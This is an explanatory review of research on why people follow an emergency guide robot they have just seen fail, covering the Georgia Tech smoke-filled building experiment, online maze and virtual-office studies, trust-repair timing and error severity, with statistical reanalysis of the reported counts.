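# Why people follow a robot they have just seen fail

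## The puzzle and the explanations offered for it

In the study of how people deal with robots, overtrust means relying on a robot more than its abilities or the risk justifies. An often-cited case comes from research on evacuation robots, which would lead people out of a building during a fire. In 2016, Paul Robinette and four colleagues at Georgia Tech reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 people in a simulated fire followed such a robot towards an unfamiliar exit, although half of them had watched it lose its way a few minutes before.

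In Georgia Tech's announcement, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), Robinette says the team expected people to abandon a robot guide that had already proved unreliable. They had good reason to expect this, because people in the team's earlier simulations did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. A meta-analysis of 11 articles, cited in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), had also found that performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust in a robot (a correlation of 0.34). Habit should have worked against the robot as well. People often stay put when a fire alarm sounds, and those who do leave sometimes pass a nearby emergency exit to reach the entrance they know. Yet this robot's followers went where it pointed, which was away from the entrance they had used.

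Engineers still treat this as a risk. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), on robots that share a building with an evacuating crowd, cites the danger that people will blindly follow a malfunctioning robot, and favours robots that keep out of people's way over robots that lead them. The behaviour is better established than its causes. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the group of Alan Wagner, who co-authored the 2016 paper, acknowledges that the earlier evacuation work left many factors unexplored.

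### Following, trusting and saying so

Compliance means doing what the robot directs or asks, whatever the person believes about the robot. Trust, as *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) defines it, is the belief that another party will act to reduce a risk one has taken by depending on that party. Older definitions call trust an attitude or a willingness, but Wagner and his co-authors preferred "belief" because a belief can be used in a calculation as evidence for a probability. Self-reported trust is what a participant says about trusting the robot, usually on a questionnaire afterwards.

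On this account, a situation calls for trust only if the person has a choice and knows it. The robot's mistakes must affect the person if they depend on it, but not if they decline. The person must be better off with a good guide than with none, and worse off with a bad one. They must also think the robot is likely enough to guide well. Someone who follows the robot because no other option came to mind has complied, but it is doubtful that they trusted it.

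Researchers watching an evacuation can see whether people follow a robot, but not whether they trust it. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, call the decision to use a system a proxy for trust, since habit or mindlessness can produce the same behaviour. Robinette and colleagues found people using a robot without reporting trust in it in an online maze task that paid a cash bonus for speed. Of 60 people whose robot had guided them badly, 42 chose it again for the next maze, and 20 of those 42 did not say that they trusted it. Twelve of the 20 said they chose it out of curiosity. The questionnaire let people answer "Trust was not involved in my decision", an option the researchers added because some pilot participants took simple disagreement to mean active distrust.

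Self-reports can also overstate people's trust in a robot. People who have just followed a robot may infer from their own action that they must have trusted it, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that participants in the smoke-filled building did this. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, adds that evacuees' recorded movements often conflict with what they say they did.

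Studies differ in the standard they use to define overtrust. Ullrich and colleagues compare a person's trust with what the machine can do, calling trust calibrated when it matches and overtrust when it exceeds the machine's abilities. *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust* (2018) uses the true risk as the standard, so a person can misjudge the danger of the place as well as the robot. In *Overtrusting robots* (2021), Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues write that people who overtrust a robot either fail to perceive its error or perceive it and do not adjust their trust. They distinguish this from complacency, in which people become less watchful, because an overtrusting person actively credits the machine with more than it can do. By any of these standards, establishing overtrust requires knowing not only that someone followed the robot, but also how good the robot was, how great the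 danger was and what else the person could have done.

### How much a failure should count

Wagner and colleagues express the risk of depending on another party as a sum. Take each loss that might occur, multiply it by its probability, and add the products:

R = Σ L × p

When someone is deciding whether to follow a robot out of a fire, L is the loss from ending up at a blocked or distant exit, and p is the chance that the robot will lead them there. The person compares R with θ, their current aversion to this type of risk, which past experience can raise or lower.

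A witnessed failure is a robot error that the participant sees before deciding whether to comply. In evacuation research, it is usually circuitous guidance, a staged error in which the robot takes a person on needless detours before arriving. Seeing the error gives the person a reason to expect more, which raises p and therefore R. Once R exceeds what the person will accept, they should refuse to follow. Wagner and colleagues predicted this refusal for the Georgia Tech building, but they list the result among the evidence that conflicts with their framework.

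But the equation does not fix how far p should rise. That depends on how much a detour reveals about the robot's knowledge of the exits. Take an example with invented numbers. A person is 95% sure that the robot holds correct exit data. A robot with correct data makes a detour on the way to the meeting room with probability 0.3, and a robot with wrong data does so with probability 0.6. The person sees a detour. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the data are correct is now

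(0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.6) = 0.285 / 0.315 ≈ 0.90

A detour is twice as likely from a robot with wrong data as from one with correct data, so seeing one halves the odds that the robot's data is correct, from 19:1 to 9.5:1. The probability falls only from 95% to about 90%.

Whether to follow the robot after the detour depends on the other way out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that being led to a wrong exit is as bad as finding the familiar entrance closed by smoke. The chance of being led to a wrong exit was 5% before the detour and is about 9.5% after it. If there is a 20% chance that the entrance is closed, following the robot is still safer. If that chance is only 7%, following was safer before the detour but is more dangerous after it. An error that gave stronger evidence of bad data would change the answer more often. If a robot with correct data made detours only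 one time in twenty, the same detour would lower the chance that this robot's data are correct from 95% to about 61%. The risk of following would then be about 39%, well above the risk of using the entrance on either assumption.

It can therefore be reasonable to follow a robot that has just failed. The arithmetic explains less well why all 13 people who saw the failure followed it. People differ in how much they think machines know, how they interpret a detour and how they rate the familiar door, so one would expect at least a few of them to decide against following the robot.

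Unanimity also limits what we can learn by comparing the two groups. When nearly everyone follows the robot in every condition, a difference between conditions cannot show up, which psychologists call a ceiling effect. The failure may have made people less likely to follow the robot without producing a single refusal. If it had lowered each person's chance of following from certainty to 90%, all 13 would still have followed about one time in four. At 80%, all 13 would have followed about one time in 18.

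### Ten explanations and what would count against them

Almost any explanation of why people follow robots fits the finding that all 26 participants followed the robot. Choosing between them requires predictions that some other result could contradict.

The Georgia Tech team first guessed that the robot had become an authority figure and that the time pressure of an emergency made people more willing to trust such a figure. If time pressure is the cause, people in a hurry should keep following a failed robot, and people with time to think should stop. The opposite behavior in either group would count against this explanation.

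The robot's authority may come partly from its official appearance. The Georgia Tech robot had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side and red lights that shone in the smoke. Wagner recommends beacon lights and forceful gestures, among other means, to give a robot "command presence", the bearing of someone in charge. If appearance keeps people following, the same robot without lettering or lights should keep fewer followers after a failure.

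Participants may instead be deferring to the experimenter. A researcher has asked them to follow a robot, and when the alarm sounds they may assume that the researcher still wants them to. Cues that suggest what the experimenter wants, and so influence participants' behaviour, are called demand characteristics. Experiments by Martin Orne and Stanley Milgram showed how much people will do for an experimenter. Evacuation studies are open to this problem because, as Wagner points out, participants know that they are in an experiment. Many studies also use a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which a hidden person controls a robot that appears to act by itself, so the robot's directions are really the experimenter's. If deference is the cause, compliance should drop when people do not know that they are being studied, and also when the experimenter openly declares the robot unreliable.

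Two of the explanations involve responsibility. Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less responsible for acting because other people are present who could act. It predicts that people in groups will comply more than people on their own, and it cannot explain why a person who is alone follows a robot. Responsibility shift means handing responsibility for the decision to the robot, which a person can do alone. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that an emergency robot offers a chance to share the blame for a bad outcome. If so, telling people beforehand that the choice and its consequences are theirs should make them less likely to follow the robot. If it makes no difference, the case for this explanation is much weaker.

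Wagner said in 2016 that people seem to think robots know more about the world than they actually do. A visitor to an unfamiliar building can't tell whether the robot has a live link to the smoke detectors, and the 95% in the worked example represents a generous guess. If this explanation is right, people should follow the robot less once they learn that it has no information they lack.

People can keep believing that a robot has the right information after it fails if they judge the error irrelevant to the new task. A robot that takes a wrong route to a meeting room might still have correct information about the exits. In the arithmetic above, a detour would then be equally likely whether the exit data are right or wrong, so the 95% would not change. Wagner and colleagues raise this possibility and note that most participants recognised the robot's early mistake, which makes it hard to argue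 that people missed it. If people are discounting the error in this way, a mistake during the evacuation should lead many more of them to stop following the robot than a mistake beforehand. Trust repair, meaning an apology, promise or piece of information intended to restore reliance after a failure, should have little effect, because the earlier error would not have reduced reliance.

People may also have followed the robot without considering its record. Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress may narrow attention to the most obvious way out, which in their building was the one the robot was pointing to. Many participants did not notice the exit sign. If narrowed attention is the cause, those who did notice it should have followed the robot less often than those who did not. A simpler possibility, which does not depend on stress, is that people saw no alternative, either because they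 did not know of another exit or because it did not occur to them that they could refuse. In that case, telling people about the other exit in advance should be enough to make them follow the robot less often. If stress narrows attention, telling them should help much less, because the alarm would keep them from thinking of the other exit.

The last explanation is that people felt no danger. Some participants saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel they were in immediate danger, and several explained the risk away as part of the experiment. L in the risk equation is then close to zero, and following a doubtful guide carries almost no risk. If so, a more convincing threat should make people more wary of a robot that has failed. Ullrich and colleagues suspect the reverse, that people rely on the robot more when their safety depends on it, and the explanations from time pressure and narrowed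 attention also predict this. An experiment that varied only the felt danger would test these opposing predictions. Ethics boards do not let researchers put participants in real danger, so the experiment could not include the strongest threats.

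## The Georgia Tech office fire experiment

Robinette and his colleagues simulated a fire with artificial smoke, a working smoke alarm and a cover story. Each participant first saw how the robot performed on an ordinary errand. A few minutes later, with smoke in the hallway, the participant had to choose between following the robot's directions and leaving the way they had come in.

### From the front door to the smoke

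Most of the volunteers were college students. Each received $10, and none knew that an emergency was coming, as Wagner notes in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, the slides of a later talk. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they expected to follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and take a comprehension test. The researchers also told them that they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room. Anyone who saw the robot go astray could therefore have assumed that it was still being developed, since researchers often test machines that do not yet work well.

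The robot was a customised Pioneer P3-AT, a research robot. In a WUSF radio interview, *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?*, Robinette described a red base with four wheels, a lighted sign above it, and two arms holding wands lit with LEDs. The arms came out of earlier design studies with 368 participants, which showed that a robot's motion alone did not tell people where to go, while a sign worked well at close range and several arms gave directions that were easy to understand. People in the smoke are therefore unlikely to have misread where the robot was pointing. A hidden researcher drove the robot, a method known as Wizard of Oz, so both the good walks and the bad ones were staged.

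On an efficient walk, the robot went straight to the meeting room. On a circuitous walk, it took the participant into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. The "Emergency Guide Robot" sign stayed unlit throughout. In the meeting room, the participant filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, the team filled the hallway with smoke, which set off the alarm.

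The participant opened the door to find smoke and the robot, which now had its sign and lights on. Its arms pointed towards a back door that the participant had never used and that had no exit sign. Following the robot meant going that way instead of towards the front door, which had an exit sign and was where the participant had come in.

Participants made this choice alone. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* describes a single participant interacting with the robot, and Robinette said in the interview that the experimenter was at the front door. This rules out diffusion of responsibility as an explanation here. The experimenter's position also matters to the idea that people were deferring to the researcher, because anyone who wanted instructions from a person had to walk away from the robot to get them. However, the researchers had asked people to follow this robot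 at the start, and nobody had withdrawn that request when the alarm went off.

People had some reason to follow the robot. According to Georgia Tech, smoke filled the hallway they had entered through, so the familiar route did not look safe. In the main experiment, the robot also directed them to a back door that was a real exit. The claim that people trusted the robot too much is therefore based on what they had seen it do earlier, not on where it sent them during the fire.

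The experiment had no group that faced the smoke without a robot, so we can't tell how many people would have chosen the back door on their own, or how many the robot drew away from the front door. People tend to leave by the door they know, so the robot probably changed many people's routes, but the evidence for that habit comes from other buildings.

### What 13 out of 13 can establish

Thirty people began the experiment. The robot led 13 of them along an efficient route and 13 along a circuitous one, and all 26 later went the way it pointed. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that two of the remaining four never left the meeting room and that the researchers removed the other two from the study.

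The two people who stayed in the room never chose an exit, so it makes sense to leave them out when measuring which exit people choose. Excluding them makes less sense when estimating how many people such a robot would get out of a building. If both had been on the circuitous walk, the robot would have moved 13 of the 15 people in that group, or 87%.

The small numbers are a bigger limitation. Let r be the share of people who would refuse to follow after a circuitous walk. The chance that 13 people in a row all follow is then (1 − r)¹³. A 95% exact interval rules out any value of r that would give this result less than 2.5% of the time, so its upper end comes from

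(1 − r)¹³ = 0.025

r = 1 − 0.025^(1/13) ≈ 0.247

The fact that all 13 people followed the robot is therefore compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from zero to about 25%. In an office tower with 400 people inside, the upper figure would mean nearly 100 people going another way.

The groups were too small for a comparison between them to reveal much. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the refusals between the groups at least as unevenly as observed. All 13 people who saw an efficient walk followed the robot, so at least five of the 13 who saw a circuitous walk would have had to refuse for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level (five refusals give p ≈ 0.04, four give p ≈ 0.10). If the circuitous walk really made a quarter of people refuse, five or more of the 13 would do so only about one time in five, and the experiment would usually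 have missed the effect.

How many people would a better test need? Take a fall in following from 95% to 75%, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. The standard approximation for the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.75)² ≈ 46.1

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Rounded up, that is 47 people per group, more than three times as many as the Georgia Tech team had.

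The experiment does rule out a collapse in the rate of following. If half of the people who saw the circuitous walk had been inclined to refuse, the chance of 13 followers in a row would have been 1 in 8,192. The team had reason to expect a large drop, because a detour had caused one in its virtual office with the same scenario. The high rate of following also doesn't seem specific to this building, since about 95% followed the robot in a later study with 112 subjects, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023).

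### Failures before the fire and during it

After everyone had followed the robot, the team ran three small exploratory conditions, with 16 people in all, to look for a failure bad enough to stop people from following it.

In one condition, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room. An experimenter apologised, said that the robot was broken again and told the participant how to find the room. When the alarm sounded, the robot was back in the hallway with its lights on, giving directions. Wagner lists five people for an "immobilized robot" and six for "incorrect guidance", which leaves five for the robot that the experimenter had declared broken. Engadget describes people following the robot even when it seemed to break down during the fire, which matches the immobilised condition. In the incorrect guidance condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and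 furniture blocking the way.

In the WUSF interview, Robinette gave the totals for all 42 participants. Thirty-seven followed the robot, two stood with it and did not move towards either exit, and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter what was going on. The team could find nothing that set these three apart from the rest. All 26 people in the main experiment had followed the robot, so the other 16 must be 11 who followed, the two who stood still and the three who went to the front door.

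The team wrote in the 2016 paper, as quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, that errors during the emergency were the "only method" it had found for getting people not to follow the robot. If so, all five people who had heard that the robot was broken must have followed it, and everyone who did not follow must have been in the remaining two conditions.

| What the robot did | People | What they did in the fire |
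|---|---|---|
| Efficient walk | 13 | 13 followed |
| Circuitous walk | 13 | 13 followed |
| Broke down on the walk; experimenter declared it broken | 5 | 5 followed |
| Immobilised (5 people) or pointed to a dark, blocked room (6 people) | 11 | 6 followed, 2 stood with the robot, 3 went to the front door |

All 31 people followed the robot when it had made no error or had made one only before the fire. When it made an error during the fire, 6 out of 11 did. If the timing of the error made no difference, the chance that all five people who did not follow would be in this second group is about 1 in 1,800. That figure is only a rough guide, because the team added the exploratory conditions after the main experiment and did not assign people at random across all five conditions. Even so, the gap is much larger than any the main comparison could have shown.

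This exception is more useful than the unanimous result for explaining why people followed the robot. It shows that people were still watching what the robot did and that some would abandon it. We would also expect it if people had treated the earlier detour as irrelevant to the fire. A robot with a correct list of exits would hardly ever point to a blocked room, so in the Bayesian terms used earlier, this error is far stronger evidence than the detour that the robot's list is wrong.

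The dark room complicates this interpretation because it gave people a reason to refuse that had nothing to do with the robot's reliability. They could see that there was no way out. Someone might turn back at the furniture and still think the robot was a good guide in general. The result is also consistent with the idea that stress narrows attention to the most obvious route, since a dark, blocked room is not an obvious route.

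The immobilised robot would separate these possibilities better, since a breakdown does not show that a particular route is closed, but only five people met it. According to the abstract of the 2016 paper, most of those who faced the dark room, meaning at least four of the six, did not leave the way they had come. At most two of Robinette's three front-door cases can therefore have come from that group, so at least one person left an immobilised robot and went to the front. It would be unwise to conclude much from one person.

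An error during the fire did not reliably lead people to safety either. Some participants followed the robot's directions to the dark room, and most of the group did not take the exit they knew. The error made people question the robot more often than it made them leave by the front door.

Wagner and colleagues later combined all the conditions in which the robot had failed, which covered 13 people from the circuitous walk and 16 from the exploratory conditions. They reported that 27 of these 29 people (93%) "followed or stood by" the robot despite its earlier mistakes. That count should not include the two who stood by. The robot was pointing somewhere and they did not go, and no one has reported that it directed anybody to wait, so standing beside it was not compliance. They might have trusted the robot and expected it to move off, or doubted it and been unable to decide what to do. They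 might also have been waiting for a researcher to end the exercise.

Robinette counted 24 of the 29 people as following the robot (83%), two as standing still and three as going to the front door. The later tally allows for only two people who neither followed nor stood still, one fewer than Robinette's three. If the later tally is right, 25 of the 29 followed (86%).

These percentages mix 18 people whose robot had failed before the fire started, all of whom followed it, with 11 whose robot was failing as they decided, so none of the percentages measures the effect of an earlier failure alone. Those 18 are the relevant group for explaining why people follow a robot they have just seen fail. Combining the detour and the breakdown into this one group lowers the upper limit on the refusal rate from about 25% to about 19%, if the two failures are alike enough to count as one.

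### What the participants said afterwards

Most people who followed the robot despite recognising its earlier mistake said they did so because it knew more than they did, or because nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray. Some pointed to the "Emergency Guide Robot" sign.

These answers support two of the explanations, superior knowledge and official appearance, but only weakly. People were explaining something they had already done. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who never mentioned the sign, so there were no refusers whose answers could be compared with theirs.

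Few people said they noticed the exit sign, and most said they concentrated on the robot, as the narrowed-attention explanation predicts. But because nobody refused to follow the robot, the main experiment again cannot show whether those who noticed the sign were less inclined to follow. Missing the sign also didn't mean they knew no way out, since all of them had come in through the front door a short time before.

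Participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, although Wagner reports a noticeable change in their scores on a confusion scale. The smoke and alarm seem to have unsettled people without convincing them that the building was on fire. Some said they had not felt in immediate danger. Wagner and colleagues report that people followed the robot whether or not they found the experiment realistic. Belief in the fire may have made no difference, but because nearly everyone followed the robot, any difference would be hard to detect.

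81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people infer this answer from their own behaviour, so it is weak evidence of what they believed at the time. A trust rating taken in the meeting room, after the detour and before the alarm, would better indicate their state of mind when they opened the door.

### How the authors' explanations changed

In 2016 the team offered several possible explanations besides the robot's authority and the time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor lists four from the paper: that participants knew they were in no real danger, that young university students trust technology more than other people do, that they followed out of politeness, and that they thought they had to follow to complete the study. The team also found it worrying that people still believed in the robot's stated purpose after it had made mistakes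 in a related task. Robinette said on the radio that if a robot says it can do something, people will generally believe it. He compared them to drivers who keep using GPS even though everyone has a story about being sent the wrong way.

By 2017 the team had reduced these ideas to two kinds of misjudgement, one about the robot's abilities or intentions and the other about the danger of the situation. Both explanations assume that people weigh the risk but get it wrong, and they correspond to the terms of the risk equation in the previous section. Someone who thinks too highly of the robot underestimates p, the chance of being led wrong, while someone who doesn't believe the fire is real underestimates L, the loss.

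The 2018 article by Wagner and colleagues goes further and questions whether people were weighing anything at all. It cites earlier research in which people became passive in emergencies and accepted most instructions, and it suggests stress hormones as a possible cause. People in that state might ignore a guide's reputation altogether, or fail to realise that they have another option. It concludes that whether trust played any part in the decision is "open to debate", a considerable retreat for a finding first published under the title of overtrust. If people never considered the robot's record, the fact that they followed it doesn't show how much they trusted it, and a worse record might not have changed their minds.

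It is hard to combine all of these accounts, because a person who thinks the smoke is part of an experiment is unlikely to be affected by stress hormones. The 26 participants all followed the robot, but they may have had different reasons. Still, the low realism scores make stress a poor explanation for the whole group. The scores also make another explanation, that people were simply getting on with the study, more plausible than its brief mention in 2016 would suggest.

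The design could test few of these ideas because the researchers varied only the robot's conduct. Everyone heard the alarm, so there was no unhurried group for comparison to measure the effect of time pressure. The sign, lights and smoke were also the same for everyone. No participants learned what information the robot had about the exits. Most participants were students, so the results neither support nor weaken the suggestion about young people and technology. The researchers also did not release anyone from the request to follow the robot, which they would have needed to do to test whether people followed it out of politeness or a wish to complete the study.

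The experiment came closest to testing deference to the experimenter when the researcher who had vouched for the robot announced that it was broken. All five people who heard this still followed the robot. This is weak evidence against the idea that they were relying on the researcher's good opinion of it, because with so few people a true refusal rate of up to 52% is still possible. The announcement also came before the fire, and by the time people had to decide, the robot was lit up and pointing, so they could reasonably suppose that someone had repaired it.

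The experiment also did not compare the robot with any other guide, so it is hard to assess whether people followed it because they saw it as an authority figure. In *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, the security writer Schneier (2016) asked how people's trust in the robot would compare with their trust in other guides, from someone in protective gear to a student in obvious panic. If people would follow the panicking student down the same hallway, the robot's authority would explain very little. A reader replied that the robot might have stood in for the person who told participants to follow it, in which case they were deferring to the experimenter's authority.

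Six years after the experiment, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* still described the effects of several other factors as speculative, including people's general attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency and how human the robot looks.

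## Screen experiments in which one failure did reduce following

The Georgia Tech team tested robot guides on screen before it filled a real hallway with smoke. It recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In both a maze, where participants' simulated survival was at stake, and a virtual office, one failure cut following by about half or more. Several of the supposed causes of following, including time pressure and emergency signs on the robot, were also present on screen, so these results help narrow down why people followed the robot in the real building.

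### Two mazes with the same odds and different stakes

In the maze experiments that Robinette and colleagues published in 2017, participants used the arrow keys to steer through office-like corridors and find the exit. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to have a robot guide them, and the researchers counted this as the decision to use the robot. An efficient robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds, a circuitous one took about 90 seconds, and an "incorrect" one drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. Each robot behaved the same way in the second round, but participants did not know this in advance.

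The team chose these two failures because people could recognise them. In pilot studies, some participants spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that was endlessly searching the maze, and others did not understand that a robot pushing against a wall had failed. Some people who stay with a failing robot haven't noticed the failure.

One maze offered a $1 bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. In the other, the participant's character survived only by getting out within 60 seconds. The examples shown beforehand set the odds. In the money maze, people with a good robot typically earned about $1, people with a bad one about nothing, and people on their own about 50 cents. If q is the chance that the robot guides well, using it pays when

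q × $1 + (1 − q) × $0 > $0.50, so q > 0.5

In the survival maze, people with a good robot typically survived, people with a bad one typically did not, and about half of those on their own did. Following the robot therefore again breaks even with going alone when the chance that the robot is good is about one half.

In the money maze, the share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53 percentage points after a failure, to 40% (24 of 60). Use of the robot fell much less, with 70% choosing it again after a failure compared with 83% after efficient guidance. That 13-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.172), but it could also be real. Its 95% interval runs from about 4 points in the failed robot's favour to 31 points against it.

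In the survival maze, 29 of the 30 people with an efficient robot chose it again, but only about half of the 60 whose robot had failed did. The paper's text reports a 50% drop and its test statistic matches 30 people still following, so its table of comments, which adds up to 31, is probably off by one. Self-reported trust again fell by 53 points. People were also warier from the start. In the first round, 70% chose the robot, compared with 85% in the money maze, and many of those who declined said they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine.

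The effect of a failure on use was thus about 33 points larger in the survival maze (95% interval roughly 11 to 56). This supports the prediction that people who feel more danger will be more careful about a robot that has failed, and it counts against Ullrich and colleagues' suspicion that danger makes people rely on it more. The evidence is weaker because the team recruited separately for the two mazes and also changed the robot. The survival maze's robot had waving arms and emergency signs, and a countdown ran in the middle of the screen. Fewer people kept following the failed robot in that maze, which suggests that an official appearance or time pressure isn't enough to keep people following.

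### Why some people kept following

Participants gave several reasons in their comments for choosing a robot again after it had failed. The table combines participants who said they trusted the robot with those who did not.

| Reason for using the robot again after it failed | Money maze | Survival maze |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 15 | 13 |
| Better than having no guide | 9 | 8 |
| Hope that it would do better | 6 | 6 |
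| Had not noticed that it performed poorly | 6 | 2 |
| It moved quickly, so it seemed trustworthy | 0 | 2 |

The numbers are only a rough guide, because some people gave more than one reason and the researchers did not list every comment. Curiosity was the most common reason in both mazes, but people in a real fire are unlikely to act out of curiosity. This suggests that many participants treated even the survival maze as a game, although others wrote that they had felt real pressure to get out.

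Wagner and colleagues later wrote that people who did not trust the robot in the money maze kept using it because they thought it was better than no guidance. The participants' comments offer little support for this. Only two of the 20 people who used the failed robot without saying they trusted it gave that reason, and it was more common among people who did say they trusted it. It was also a poor reason, because by the odds they had seen, a person did better alone than with a bad guide.

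Fewer people used the robot without reporting trust in it when more was at stake. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), an earlier account of the same experiments, reports that 26% of all participants in the money maze did so in the second round, compared with 12% in the survival maze.

The maze results are hard to apply to the building because the robot in the mazes failed at the same task it was about to repeat, finding an exit. That failure was strong evidence about the next round. In the building, the robot's earlier error was on a different task, so people could discount it more easily.

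### The virtual office

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) describes a virtual office that removes this difference. The robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by way of another room, which it circled. Participants then answered on screen whether the robot had done a good job, and had a box to explain their answer. On the next screen, they read that there was a fire alarm and that anyone who did not get out quickly would not survive. They also read that they could take any path and that their choice would not affect their pay.

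Participants had 30 seconds, and a timer showed the time left to a tenth of a second. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit. A standard exit sign pointed to another exit about as far away, and the main entrance was also open.

In the emergency, 40 of the 56 people (71%) whose robot had taken the direct route followed it, compared with 14 of the 58 (24%) whose robot had taken the detour. All but one of the people in the direct-route group said the robot had done a good job, compared with 21 in the detour group. Self-reported trust was 66% in the direct-route group and 21% in the detour group.

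Three quarters of these participants abandoned the robot while a countdown was running, so time pressure alone is not enough to make people follow a robot they have just seen fail. It might still contribute when combined with something the virtual office lacked, such as real smoke or a researcher in the building.

The result also weakens the idea that people naturally treat a detour to a meeting room as irrelevant to finding an exit, since most online participants counted it against the robot. If people in the building had been only as willing to follow the robot as the online participants were after a detour, the chance of all 13 following it would have been about 1 in 100 million.

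People also followed an efficient robot more often in the building than in the virtual office. All 13 followed it in the building, compared with 71% in the virtual office. If the building's rate had also been 71%, all 13 would have followed only about one time in 80. Something about the building seems to have raised following in general, whether or not the robot had made a mistake. How people excuse errors cannot explain that part of the difference.

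Most people who refused to follow the robot online took an obvious alternative. Across all versions of the experiment, 126 of the 149 people who did not follow it took the nearby marked exit, and only 11 went back to the main entrance. In the building, by contrast, few participants said they had noticed the exit sign.

### Apologies, promises and when they work

The virtual office was built to study trust repair, so in most versions the robot took the detour and then displayed a message in a speech bubble. Some people saw an apology or a promise as soon as they reached the meeting room. Others saw one during the emergency, when they had to decide whether to follow. The counts below are derived from the group sizes and significance tests that Robinette and colleagues published. Adding the 40 people who followed the efficient robot gives the published total of 170 followers.

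| Message after the detour | Followed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 58 | 24% |
| Promise on reaching the meeting room | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Apology on reaching the meeting room | 14 of 34 | 41% |
| Empty speech bubble during the emergency | 15 of 38 | 39% |
| Apology during the emergency | 21 of 34 | 62% |
| Promise during the emergency | 26 of 33 | 79% |
| "This exit is closer" during the emergency | 30 of 41 | 73% |

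Early messages did not raise following significantly above the 24% for a silent robot. All three late messages did, to about the level for a robot that had made no mistake. The empty bubble is a stricter comparison for the late messages, because it tests whether people were only responding to something new on the screen. The promise and the statement about the exit clearly did better than the empty bubble, but the apology's advantage could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06).

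The evidence that timing matters is also uneven. A promise worked better late than early (p = 0.003), but the difference for an apology was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The researchers suggest that a promise to do better "next time" may seem empty because there may be no next time, whereas "this time" refers to a decision the person is facing.

"This exit is closer" implied that the robot knew something participants didn't, so the result is relevant to the belief that robots know more than people do. Participants accepted the statement without checking it, although the exit was not noticeably closer than the marked one. Those few words were enough to make people follow the robot despite an error that had stopped most people from following it. A later simulation with crowds, *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues,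 2020), also found that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot.

Excluding people who could not later identify the robot's message may have inflated the results for late messages. After the exclusions, 56 and 58 people remained in the two groups without a speech bubble, but only 25 to 41 remained in each group with one. People who ran straight for the exit sign may never have read a late message, while those who followed the robot had the bubble in view, so the exclusions would remove refusers more often than followers. Early messages appeared in the meeting room, before anyone had chosen a route, so this bias should be weaker for them.

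Nayyar and Wagner (2018) repeated the comparison in *When Should a Robot Apologize?* and again found a large gap, with 23% following after an early message and 70% after a late one. They used a similar exclusion rule, which removed 234 of 558 participants, so the replication has the same problem. When the late message stayed up for only three seconds, 53% followed. Nayyar and Wagner took this as a sign that people need time to absorb the message.

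Nayyar and Wagner also shortened the survey between the error and the emergency. Following then rose to 33% after an early message and fell to 58% after a late one. They suggest that memories of both the apology and the mistake fade, but neither change was statistically significant.

The researchers also ran a version without an emergency, in which they removed the alarm and the visible timer and simply asked people to leave the building. After an early message, 42% followed the robot, compared with 23% in the emergency. After a late message, 50% followed, compared with 70% in the emergency. Neither difference is significant on its own, but the timing of the message mattered much more under the time pressure of the emergency, where the gap between early and late was 47 percentage points instead of 8 (p ≈ 0.01).

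Urgency did not raise following in both cases, as it should have if it simply made people follow robots. The pattern fits narrowed attention better, with hurried people relying on whatever is in front of them when they decide. That could be a robot's promise or an exit sign, so narrowed attention need not favour the robot. Nayyar and Wagner describe choices without the emergency as approximately random, but participants could see three ways to go, so random choice would have sent only a third of them after the robot.

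### The size of the error

The detour in the virtual office delayed people slightly and did no harm, but robots can make much worse mistakes. *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples’ Trust* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the size of an error matters, using an online storyboard about a home robot called Jace. Jace performed ten tasks. In one version it made no mistakes. In the others it got the first three and last three tasks wrong and the middle four right. The errors in each group of three were either all small or all severe.

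The team had asked 50 other people to rate possible errors from 1 to 7. In a fuller account of the work, *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018) report that putting a phone in the toaster to charge it averaged 6.2, and putting a drink on the wrong side of the table averaged 2.6.

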